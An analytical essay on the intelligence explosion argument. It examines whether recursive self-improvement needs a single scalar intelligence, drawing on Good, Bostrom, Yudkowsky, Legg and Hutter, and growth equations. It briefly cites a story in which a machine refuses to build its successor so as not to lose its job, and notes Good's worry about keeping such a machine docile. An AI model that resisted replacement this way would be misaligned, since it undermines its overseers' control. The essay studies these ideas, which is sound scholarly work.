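# Does the intelligence explosion argument need intelligence to be a single quantity that raises itself?

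## The argument and what it would mean for intelligence to raise itself

Proponents of the intelligence explosion argument hold that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design a machine better than itself, that the second machine would design a third, and that enough such steps would leave human ability far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who named it. The argument matters in practice today because the leading AI companies aim to automate their own research and development (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

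In the simplest version of the argument, human engineers build a system that is somewhat better than they are at designing AI systems, and they have it design its successor. The successor is better than the first system at many things, including designing AI systems. It then designs a third system, and the third designs a fourth. In a passage quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon describe a machine that "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

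Computer chip design has long had this kind of feedback. Faster chips run better design software, which helps engineers design faster chips, but this has not led to runaway improvement. Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs in how much of the work it takes over. Each improved AI system makes the workforce that builds the next one larger, smarter and faster, and as AI systems replace people on more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work.

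Such a loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Writers disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology, while others reserve it for full automation. Ord uses it broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work and for loops whose gains soon fade. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun on a small scale, since AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and written some of the code for newer AI systems.

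Critics object that "better" in this story has to mean the same thing at every step and name something that a system can have more of. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) complained that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Davis expected Bostrom to answer that this was only a simplification, but he thought the argument depended heavily on it. Without it, he thought, Bostrom had a much weaker case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence. Some quantities, such as processing speed and memory size, do behave as the argument requires, but Davis argued that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

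The December 2018 forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom changes what he means by "intelligence" partway through his argument. He first argues that a superintelligent machine would beat people at building AI, because building AI is a cognitive task and the machine beats people at virtually all of those. Here intelligence means a wide assortment of skills. He then argues that the machine's intelligence would grow in proportion to its own level, which requires intelligence to be one measurable quantity. The essay concludes that he faces a dilemma. If intelligence is an assortment of skills, there may be no single variable to put into an equation for its growth, and a machine might have to improve many distinct abilities, each in the right way and in the right balance, to become a better designer. If intelligence is a single quantity, self-reinforcing growth makes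 sense, but a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI, like one that passes IQ tests and does little else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, defended Bostrom in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The paper points out that Bostrom himself called one-dimensionality a simplifying assumption, and it replaces the dispute over it with five narrower questions. One is whether early improvements in a self-improving skill would lead to faster ones or keep stalling. Another is whether such a cascade would also improve other abilities. Neither question mentions a single number for intelligence, which suggests that "a quantity that raises itself" combines several claims that a critic could accept or reject separately.

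### Six separable claims

Spelled out, the phrase contains at least these:

1. One scale ranks all systems.
2. Distances on that scale mean something.
3. An improvement can raise the quantity as a unit.
4. The level of the quantity sets the speed of its own increase.
5. The returns do not fall off too fast.
6. Raising the quantity raises most other abilities.

The first claim is that intelligence is a scalar, meaning that one number expresses it and any two systems compare as higher, lower or equal. The alternative is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose system A scores 9 at mathematical proof and 5 at programming, while system B scores 6 and 7. Each is better at one task, so neither ranks above the other in a partial order. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) takes the standard approach of combining the scores on all tasks with an aggregator,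 a function that returns one number and never goes down when a score goes up. Such a function is always available, but different ones can rank the same systems differently. Adding the two scores puts A ahead by 14 to 13, while counting programming double puts B ahead by 20 to 19. The choice of weights decides exactly those comparisons that the partial order left open, so a defender of the first claim needs to give a reason for the weights.

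Claim 2 requires a cardinal scale, on which the size of a difference or a ratio has meaning, rather than just a ranking. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which means they have improved exponentially on the strength scale. Both scales put the programs in the same order, so a ranking cannot show which description is right. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises the same worry about intelligence, since a rise that looks explosive on one measure may look ordinary on another.

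Even a good cardinal scale may not measure anything that a designer can improve directly. A decathlon total ranks athletes, and its points have agreed sizes, but athletes raise their totals by training for individual events such as the javelin or the 1,500 metres, and muscle that helps in one can hurt in the other. According to Claim 3, intelligence is different, and a designer can make a system more intelligent overall, just as an engineer can make a computer faster.

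Water in a reservoir satisfies the first three claims but does not increase its own inflow. Money in a savings account does increase itself, because the interest depends on the balance, so it also satisfies claim 4. This kind of self-application distinguishes an intelligence explosion from ordinary technical progress, however fast.

This feedback does not guarantee an explosion, because each further gain may be harder to achieve than the last. Bostrom calls the difficulty of making a system more intelligent "recalcitrance". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) analyses the case where recalcitrance rises with intelligence, which its author says Bostrom leaves out. The system still uses its intelligence to improve itself, so the feedback remains, but its growth approaches a constant amount per unit of time and there is no explosion. Claim 5 covers this possibility.

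The loop can run without claim 6. A machine might for a long time use its skill at improving AI to increase that same skill, while its grasp of chemistry or human psychology stayed about the same. But most people who worry about an intelligence explosion worry about what the resulting machine could do in the world, and that worry depends on claim 6 or some substitute for it.

### The growth equation

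Many models of an intelligence explosion start from a single line:

dI/dt = k I^p

Here I is the measure of intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the level of intelligence affects the speed. Ord writes this exponent as r, but this report uses p because economists use r for returns to research effort, a different quantity. Doubling I multiplies the speed by 2 to the power p, so the speed stays the same if p is 0, grows by a factor of about 1.4 if p is 0.5, doubles if p is 1, and quadruples if p is 2.

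Let I equal 1 at the start and let k be 0.1 a year. Every version then has the same initial growth rate, 0.1 a year. Solving the equation for I after t years gives 1 + 0.1t for p = 0, (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2.

| Exponent | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
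| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no finite value | no finite value |

At year five, an observer with a rough measure of I might not be able to tell the four curves apart. By year nine, the last is well above the others. With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit inside ten years, so the curve passes every finite level before year ten. Ord calls growth "singular" when the model's quantity exceeds every finite level before a fixed date. In this equation, that happens exactly when p is above 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of growth for AI, in 1985, and adds that people now also use "singularity" for rapid AI progress without such a date.

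Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow the curve to infinity. A population of bacteria grows exponentially only until it runs short of food, but an exponential still describes its early growth well. Singular growth could likewise fit a stretch of AI progress and then fail near some ceiling. Ord also cautions that the equation lets improvements feed back at every instant, while real systems take time to design and train. If p stays at 2 but the gains arrive once a year, with each round adding 0.1 × I² at the level reached so far, I is about 6.1 after ten rounds and remains finite at every later date. Singular growth would require the rounds themselves to shrink quickly towards zero length.

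The equation depends on the first four claims. Using a single letter I assumes that one scale ranks every system. Speeds and powers of I make sense only if distances and ratios on that scale do. A rise in I has no parts, so the equation cannot represent a gain in one skill at the expense of another. For any p above zero, the level of I affects how fast I increases. Claim 5 is a claim about p. Claim 6 is not in the equation, because the solution for p = 2 is the same whether the other abilities rise with I or lag behind.

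A critic who refutes claim 1 therefore rules out the equation, at least when the variable I stands for intelligence. The argument might survive if I stood for something narrower, such as skill at AI research, provided claims 1 to 4 hold up better for it.

### Two meanings of "explosion"

How small p can be before claim 5 fails depends on what counts as an explosion, and authors define it differently. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the case where AI systems are enough to make progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. With k constant, the equation gives self-sustaining acceleration when p is above 1, but the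 acceleration need not last, because the strength of the feedback can change.

Growth can meet either definition without meeting the other. If p is 1.1 and k stays at 0.1, growth is singular and so meets the strict definition, but the singularity is a hundred years away. After ten years I has reached 2.87, hardly above the 2.72 of plain exponential growth, so the looser definition is not met because years of progress have not shrunk to months. If p is 1 and automation makes k ten times larger, I reaches 2.72 after one year instead of ten. That meets the looser definition, but growth remains exponential and so never meets the strict one. Ord similarly warns that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress every year, with many of the dangers, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

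The looser definition does not strictly require claim 4 either. If p = 0, the level of I does not affect how fast I grows, but a single tenfold jump in k would still compress ten years of progress into one. Chan and colleagues expect a feedback loop and describe it as the mechanism, but a one-off speed-up would meet their definition without it.

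## What Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine contributes

The best-known statement of the argument does not use a number for intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasons that designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. He concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

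All this takes him only a few lines. Most of the chapter's fifty or so pages present a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which he offers as a guide to building the first such machine. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at designing machines.
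4. So it could design machines better than itself.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good doesn't explain why a machine that designs better than humans could also improve on itself, but a reason is easy to supply. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a much better designer should be able to design a better one. This assumes that the humans left room for improvement. It also assumes that the machine can outdo all its designers together, whereas Good compares it only with "any man". A large team, or a whole field working for decades, would probably build the first one, and the machine could be far better than each of those people but still get less done than the whole group.

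A reply could be built from Good's earlier papers. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) thought the transition from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones" would probably be short. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) points out that machines could link up and act as a single machine, while human committees have to communicate by speech, which is slow. But these are extra assumptions, since the 1965 definition sets no condition on how many machines there are, how fast they work or what they cost to run.

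### Better at everything

Suppose there were only three intellectual activities (mathematical proof, translation and machine design) and the best human score in each was 10. If twice that score counts as "far" better, a machine that scores 30, 20 and 20 is ultraintelligent, and so is one that scores 20, 40 and 25. The first is better at proof and the second is better at translation and design, and Good's definition gives no reason to rank one above the other.

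The definition therefore rests on a partial order. Applying it requires comparing a machine with a human at each activity and telling a wide margin from a narrow one. It does not require adding a score in proof to a score in translation, so the two scores need not share a unit. Nor do they need to be weighted, because a machine that beats a person at every activity has the higher total under any positive weights.

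For this reason Davis's complaint about one-dimensional intelligence does not touch Good's definition. A critic could hold that intelligence is a loose bundle of unrelated skills and still understand perfectly well what it would mean for a machine to be better at all of them. (The critic might doubt that "all the intellectual activities" picks out a definite list, but that is a different complaint.)

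In the same chapter, Good says he regards probabilities, in the sense of degrees of belief or of logical support, as "partially ordered only", but he does not say the same about intelligence. In a partial order, some pairs of items may not be ranked against each other.

### Why "all" activities?

Only machine design takes part in the feedback. If the first premise said "machine design" instead of "every intellectual activity", the machine could still design a better machine, for the same reason. Good had already published such a version in his 1959 paper, where he does not require the machine to be able to translate or write poetry. He asks only for a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, for people to put it to work on designing a better one. He writes that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

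Under Good's 1965 definition, an ultraintelligent machine is good at designing machines, so this needs no separate argument. But the definition is so demanding that it would exclude a machine that beat every human at everything except poetry, even if that machine had been designing its own successors for years. An ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start the feedback, but a less capable machine might start it much earlier.

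Generality matters more to Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left behind. Skill at design alone would not support that conclusion, since people might still be better historians or negotiators. But an ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses people in every intellectual activity before it has designed anything, so an explosion could widen the gap but would not create it. Even if later machines turned out to be specialists, people would not catch up at anything as long as the first machine was still running.

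Designing intelligent machines may itself require general ability. Good's chapter is an early attempt at such a design, and it draws on neurophysiology, probability theory, the philosophy of meaning and methods for indexing libraries. If designing better machines requires all of these, then a machine that is superhuman at design has to be good at many other things as well, and the definition's requirement that it surpass people in "all" intellectual activities is less excessive than it looks.

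### What the argument leaves out

Good infers an intelligence explosion directly from the claim that a machine could design better machines. That inference depends on several further assumptions, and the philosopher David Chalmers later added premises of this kind to the argument.

For the explosion to continue, a "better" machine must be better at designing machines. A successor can be better than its maker in many ways, and most of them don't help it design the next machine. For example, a machine that designs a superb translator has designed a better machine in one sense, but the translator may be no better at design.

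The improvements also have to be large enough. The word "far" in Good's definition describes the gap between the machine and humans, but the definition doesn't specify how much better the machine's successor must be. Suppose that the first machine scores 20 for design skill and its successors score 24, 26, 27 and 27.5, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine could go on designing a better designer than itself forever without any of them reaching 28.

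The argument needs a scale again at this point. If we replace each score s with 1/(28 − s), the same five machines score 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, doubling each time, and their order stays the same. So anyone who says the steps are large enough has to say on what scale and give a reason for using it. That scale only has to measure skill at design, so intelligence as a whole could still lack one.

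Finally, the steps have to continue at a decent pace. Good discusses one way they might stop, from a science fiction story he had read in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that even a selfish machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That addresses the motive, but someone still has to pay for the equipment and make it. Design is an intellectual activity in a way that paying for a machine and assembling it are not, so a machine could surpass everyone at all intellectual activities and still wait years for parts. Good was aware of this problem for the first machine. He thought the money would be hard to raise before the machine existed, and that without better theory the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". An ultraintelligent machine could presumably supply better theory, but it might not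 supply enough to make experiments cheap.

The steps would also stop at a ceiling, if there is one. In the 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into problems of organisation that it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. That might explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. But he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make a person top-heavy, which would be no obstacle for a machine. He thought it "odds on" that machines face no such ceiling. The point about heads is a fair reason to expect some room above the human level, but we can't tell from it how much.

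### Two test cases

A machine that was superhuman at designing machines but mediocre or useless at everything else would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but it could still start the feedback. If its successors keep getting better at design, by large enough steps, then skill at machine design explodes and human designers fall far behind, though human chemists and translators might not.

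How far the consequences spread depends on what the machine can design. If it can design only better copies of itself, the explosion stays within machine design. If it can also design a machine that is superhuman at chemistry, people could get superhuman chemistry from a designer that is not a chemist. Designers often lack the skills they build into machines. Good observed in 1962 that computer programs had already found some proofs that were better than those their programmers would have thought of. So a machine that did not meet the "all activities" clause would still leave humans behind in every activity if it could design a wide enough range of other machines.

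Suppose a machine is superhuman at everything, and its successors improve at everything except design. On the three activities used above, with design third, the first machine scores 20, 20 and 20, its successor 30, 30 and 20, and the next 40, 40 and 20. All of these machines are ultraintelligent. Each successor is better than its maker at two activities and equal at the third, so its total is higher with any positive weights. Every premise Good states is true of these machines.

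Yet there is no reason to expect an explosion, because each machine is exactly as good a designer as the one before. A designer of constant skill can go on improving a product for a long time, but nothing in the series makes progress speed up. This corresponds to an exponent p of 0 in the growth equation.

It may well be that any machine with better mathematics, recall and judgement would also be a better designer, in which case no such series could exist. But this claim about how abilities are related does not follow from the definition of ultraintelligence, and it would need evidence about minds or machines. Defenders of Good's argument need either this claim or an explicit premise that the successors improve at design.

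### Did Good think of intelligence as one quantity?

Outside the argument itself, Good often wrote as if machines would rise through ordered levels of intelligence. In 1962 Good guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and a further small percentage would pay for "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In the 1965 chapter, Good replaced the lizard with an ape and wrote that most of the struggle would be to reach the ape's level.

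The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

These remarks do assume levels, and they are the closest Good comes to arguing that steps beyond the human level would be large relative to the effort involved. But they concern spending more money on a machine, not what one machine could do in designing another. Good addresses design more directly when he supposes that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be able to learn to become ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed machine might do equally well with ten trillion.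 On those figures, which he meant only as an illustration, good design reduces the number of components needed by a factor of ten thousand. A better designer could therefore gain a lot, but in this illustration the gain is finite.

Elsewhere Good treats abilities separately. He expected people and machines to play chess best in close partnership, because machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people were more imaginative. In 1962 he allowed that machines might have an immense memory and only "a modicum of intelligence". The one large number he attaches to an ultraintelligent machine measures its worth. Another author had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine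 might instead make the human race redundant.

Good seems to have used levels of intelligence as a rough guide to cost, without a theory of what they measured. Someone who rejects such levels can drop the references to the lizard, the ape and the doubled price without changing the five steps of the argument. But they would lose Good's reasons for thinking that ultraintelligent machines would come soon after human-level ones.

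### "Unquestionably"

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence as an example of the common mistake of assuming that fully automating AI research is enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. Based on their economic models, they say an explosion may not follow if returns diminish or if a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, limits the feedback. Neither reason depends on whether intelligence is a single quantity. A machine could fully meet Good's definition and still face both problems, because even if it is better than every human at finding improvements, the next one may be hard to find or take many experiments.

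They use "explosion" to mean singular growth, while Good used the word much more loosely. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. The explosion he describes there is in science as a whole, with machines working on all the hardest problems and fields such as medicine making "giant strides every month". A large number of ultraintelligent machines might bring that about even if none of them ever designed a better one. The machines would need to be general, so the "all activities" clause could play the role here that the feedback plays in the 1965 argument.

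Even this milder explosion is open to question. In a note at the end of the same essay, the editor warns that some scientific problems might be so hard that a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make any appreciable progress on them.

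## Models that treat intelligence as one number, and the choice of scale

Bostrom's version of the argument has what Good's lacks, a number for intelligence and an equation for its growth. In his 2014 book he writes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, and doubling it halves the progress that the same effort produces. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone says how to quantify its terms, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* notes that he gives no units for any of them. But Bostrom then solves the equation for two cases, which requires numbers.

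### Bostrom's two cases

The effort comes from the system, the project building it and the rest of the world. Early on, people supply almost all of it. Bostrom calls the point where the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined the "crossover". After that point, any gain in the system's ability adds substantially to the effort behind its next improvement.

In the simpler case, recalcitrance stays constant at R, and all the effort comes from the system and equals its intelligence, I. Then dI/dt = I/R, which is the growth equation with exponent p = 1, so intelligence grows exponentially. The doubling time depends on R, and Bostrom thinks it could be seconds in some scenarios.

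The case that gives singular growth begins before the crossover. People supply a constant effort c, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which Bostrom says is roughly the historical rate for computer hardware and software combined. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. Bostrom supposes that this continues after the crossover, when the system adds its own effort I to the human effort c:

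dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. As I rises, c matters less, and the equation approaches the version with p = 2. The singularity comes exactly one old doubling time after the crossover, so if capacity had been doubling every ten years, the singularity would come ten years after the crossover.

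Bostrom offers these cases as illustrations and expects the pattern to fail near physical limits, if not sooner. He also argues that recalcitrance could be low around the human level. A machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, might master a large library within weeks, and a project whose system runs on cheap hardware could buy much more. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of his chapter, one reader doubted that such easy gains would remain, since developers would probably have used them already to reach the human level.

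*Don't Fear the Reaper* wrongly says that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first, and he compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is harder and the last pieces are easy again. But he doesn't solve a case in which recalcitrance rises.

### What the number measures

Bostrom's 18-month doubling time comes from computing, and he says that a system whose capacity has grown a thousandfold has reached "speed superintelligence", meaning it thinks as people do but much faster. So the example works best if I stands for speed, because it is much clearer what a thousandfold increase in speed means than what a thousandfold increase in intelligence means.

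Another reader in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* asked how to score a computer twice as powerful as another. It might count as twice as smart if scored by how many square roots it computes in a given time, or as smarter by only a constant amount if scored by how many days ahead it can predict the weather.

The answer can decide whether the model explodes. Suppose that a second modeller counts doublings, so that a system with twice the capacity is one point more intelligent. She looks at the same history, in which constant human effort has added one point every 18 months, and concludes that recalcitrance has been constant. Like Bostrom, she assumes that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself. She places the crossover at 10 points (an arbitrary choice), so her equation for the number of points N, with time in months, is:

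dN/dt = (1 + N/10) / 18

In her model, the system takes about six years after the crossover to increase its capacity a thousandfold, compared with less than 18 months in Bostrom's. Her model also has no singularity, although both modellers agree about everything that happens before the crossover.

They disagree about how much more a system contributes to research when its capacity doubles. Bostrom assumes that its contribution doubles, while she assumes that it rises by a fixed amount. Bostrom's assumption is more natural if I stands for speed, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast does about twice as much thinking. But if I stands for intelligence in a broader sense, there is no obvious reason to prefer either assumption. Calling both quantities "intelligence" makes it easy to miss that their disagreement is empirical.

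### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts by treating self-improvement as an investment. A machine uses some of its thinking to improve its own thinking, by finding better algorithms or obtaining more and faster computers, and then reinvests the improved thinking. Yudkowsky asks whether the returns are large enough for the cycle to continue.

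He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to by causing fissions. A chain reaction grows exponentially if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The Chicago reactor had a factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the reactor had reached the same factor without them, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes as well as on the factor.

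Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- With a factor below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, the returns to an amount of work w might be only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the return by less than 0.01.
- With a factor slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy.
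- With a factor well above 1 and short rounds, there is an intelligence explosion.

He says that these are points on a spectrum that compresses several dimensions into one. Elsewhere he usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means steering events towards preferred outcomes in many areas without using much computation. But he doubts that this definition suits the study of an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't correspond closely to most of what we can observe in history. He would prefer a separate curve for each kind of investment, such as more, faster, larger or better-designed minds. He expects better design to bring the highest returns and greater numbers the lowest. He also says there is probably no single law of returns, only evidence about different parts of a "multivariate growth function".

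Yudkowsky, unlike Bostrom, doesn't put a single quantity called intelligence into an equation. He also thinks Good's condition is much stronger than necessary. He argues that an AI as good at building AI as many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would start an explosion if anything could, even if it wasn't very good at manipulating people. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it can't write a computer science paper, which suggests that a process can produce general intelligence without having it.

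The multiplication factor still needs a scale. Physicists can count neutrons, but improvements in thinking don't come in obvious units. Suppose a system's ability goes from 100 to 110, then to 121 and then to 133.1. Each gain is 1.1 times the one before, so the factor seems to be above 1. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same four levels are 2.000, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The gains are then equal apart from rounding, so the factor seems to be exactly 1.

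Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution has a similar problem. He argues that intelligence didn't get much harder to improve, because evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is evidence about returns only if we can compare the sizes of the two steps. He admits the comparison is greatly oversimplified and hard to quantify, but still thinks it counts against sharply diminishing returns. That seems fair if the second step was at least as large as the first in whatever respect matters for building AI.

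Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein seems large to people but is tiny on the scale of minds in general. The gap may well be tiny if we measure differences in brain structure, but it is enormous if we measure contributions to physics. We can't infer directly from either measure how long AI developers would take to cross it.

### A formula for universal intelligence

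The AI researchers Legg and Hutter have made perhaps the clearest attempt at a real scalar for intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition, the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter arrived at this after surveying about 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

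Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate, with a technical limit on the total reward. An environment could be a maze, a game of chess or a simulated laboratory, and it responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

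The formula gives every agent a number, so it can rank any two agents. It has to weight some environments more than others, because there are infinitely many and, as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains, no uniform distribution can cover them all. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

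But the length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. With just two environments, a maze and a market, agent A might score 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the market, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.1. If the shortest programs are 3 bits long for the maze and 5 bits for the market, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and B wins by 0.066 to 0.053. On another machine the lengths might be swapped, and then A wins by 0.119 to 0.028.

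*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this problem can be made arbitrarily bad, because for any environment there is a reference machine that makes an agent's total depend almost entirely on its score in that environment. One possible remedy is to require a very simple reference machine, such as the one with the fewest internal states. Another is to change the kind of weighting. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can generate quickly, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) considers Leonid Levin's measure of complexity as a practical substitute for K, which nobody can compute exactly. These proposals are all reasonable, but they needn't rank agents in the same order.

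Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a higher score wouldn't imply that an agent designs better machines. An environment that rewards realistic AI research would probably take a very long program to describe, so it would have a tiny weight. An agent could therefore raise its total a great deal by getting better at simple games without improving at AI research, or become a far better AI researcher with hardly any change in its total. Agents that do well across all the simple environments might also learn to do research well, but that would be a further claim about agents. Universal intelligence is defined as a single number, but the definition doesn't imply that this number raises itself.

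### Chess ratings and returns

People disagree about more than the weights. Ord notes that some people, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, think intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, and so would divide ability by the data or computation that went into it. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems, the ranking would not determine how far apart they are.

Elo ratings, Ord's example of a logarithmic scale, show the difference. By the usual convention, 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten:

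| Elo rating | Playing strength (2000 rating = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 |
| 2400 | 10 |
| 2800 | 100 |
| 3200 | 1,000 |

A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly in the left-hand column and exponentially in the right-hand one.

The choice of scale also affects claims about returns. Yudkowsky notes that an exponential increase in computing power seems to bring a linear gain in the Elo rating of a fixed chess program, and the argument for an intelligence fizzle relies on returns of this kind. If each doubling of computing power added 60 points, quadrupling it would add 120 points, which roughly doubles playing strength. Returns that are logarithmic when measured in Elo would then be square-root returns when measured in strength, and would diminish much more slowly.

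Whether a feedback loop would die out depends on how much a gain of either kind adds to the next round of research. In chess it adds very little, because people design the programs. Yudkowsky's figures show how much those designs can matter. Deep Blue, a computer rated about 2700, performed 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3202 with about a fifth of that computing power. The difference of about 500 points corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1.

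### What taking logarithms changes

Let A be any measure of a system's ability, and let B be the natural logarithm of A. Then dB/dt = (dA/dt)/A. If A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k, so B grows linearly.

Singular growth remains singular after the change of scale. The table compares exponential growth, A = e^(0.1t), with singular growth, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), using B = log₁₀ A.

| Year | A, exponential | B, exponential | A, singular | B, singular |
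|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 0.39 | 10 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 0.43 | 100 | 2 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 0.43 | 1,000 | 3 |

In the last column, B takes nine years to gain its first point, but only 0.9 years to gain the next and 0.09 years to gain the one after that. It passes every finite level before year ten, just as A does. If a quantity rises without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, even though taking logarithms makes large numbers smaller.

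Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. The measure A, its logarithm and its square root are all similar in this sense. If one of them has a singularity, the others have one on the same date, so a forecaster interested only in singular growth can use any of them.

Claims about acceleration depend more on the choice of scale. If A grows as t^10, it keeps accelerating, but its logarithm, 10 log(t), keeps slowing down. Some growth is faster than any exponential but has no singularity, as when A = e^(e^t). The logarithm of A then grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly.

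### Measures that stop at 100 per cent

Some measures differ in that one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Ord gives the example of reliability, the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, and mean time between failures, the average time that it works before it makes a mistake. When reliability reaches 100 per cent, mean time between failures becomes infinite. The infinity is real on that measure, but it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task.

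Ord describes this with a distinction from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, some quantities became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the centre, came from his choice of coordinates and disappears under a different one. A singularity in mean time between failures is likewise a "coordinate singularity", since it disappears when we measure reliability instead.

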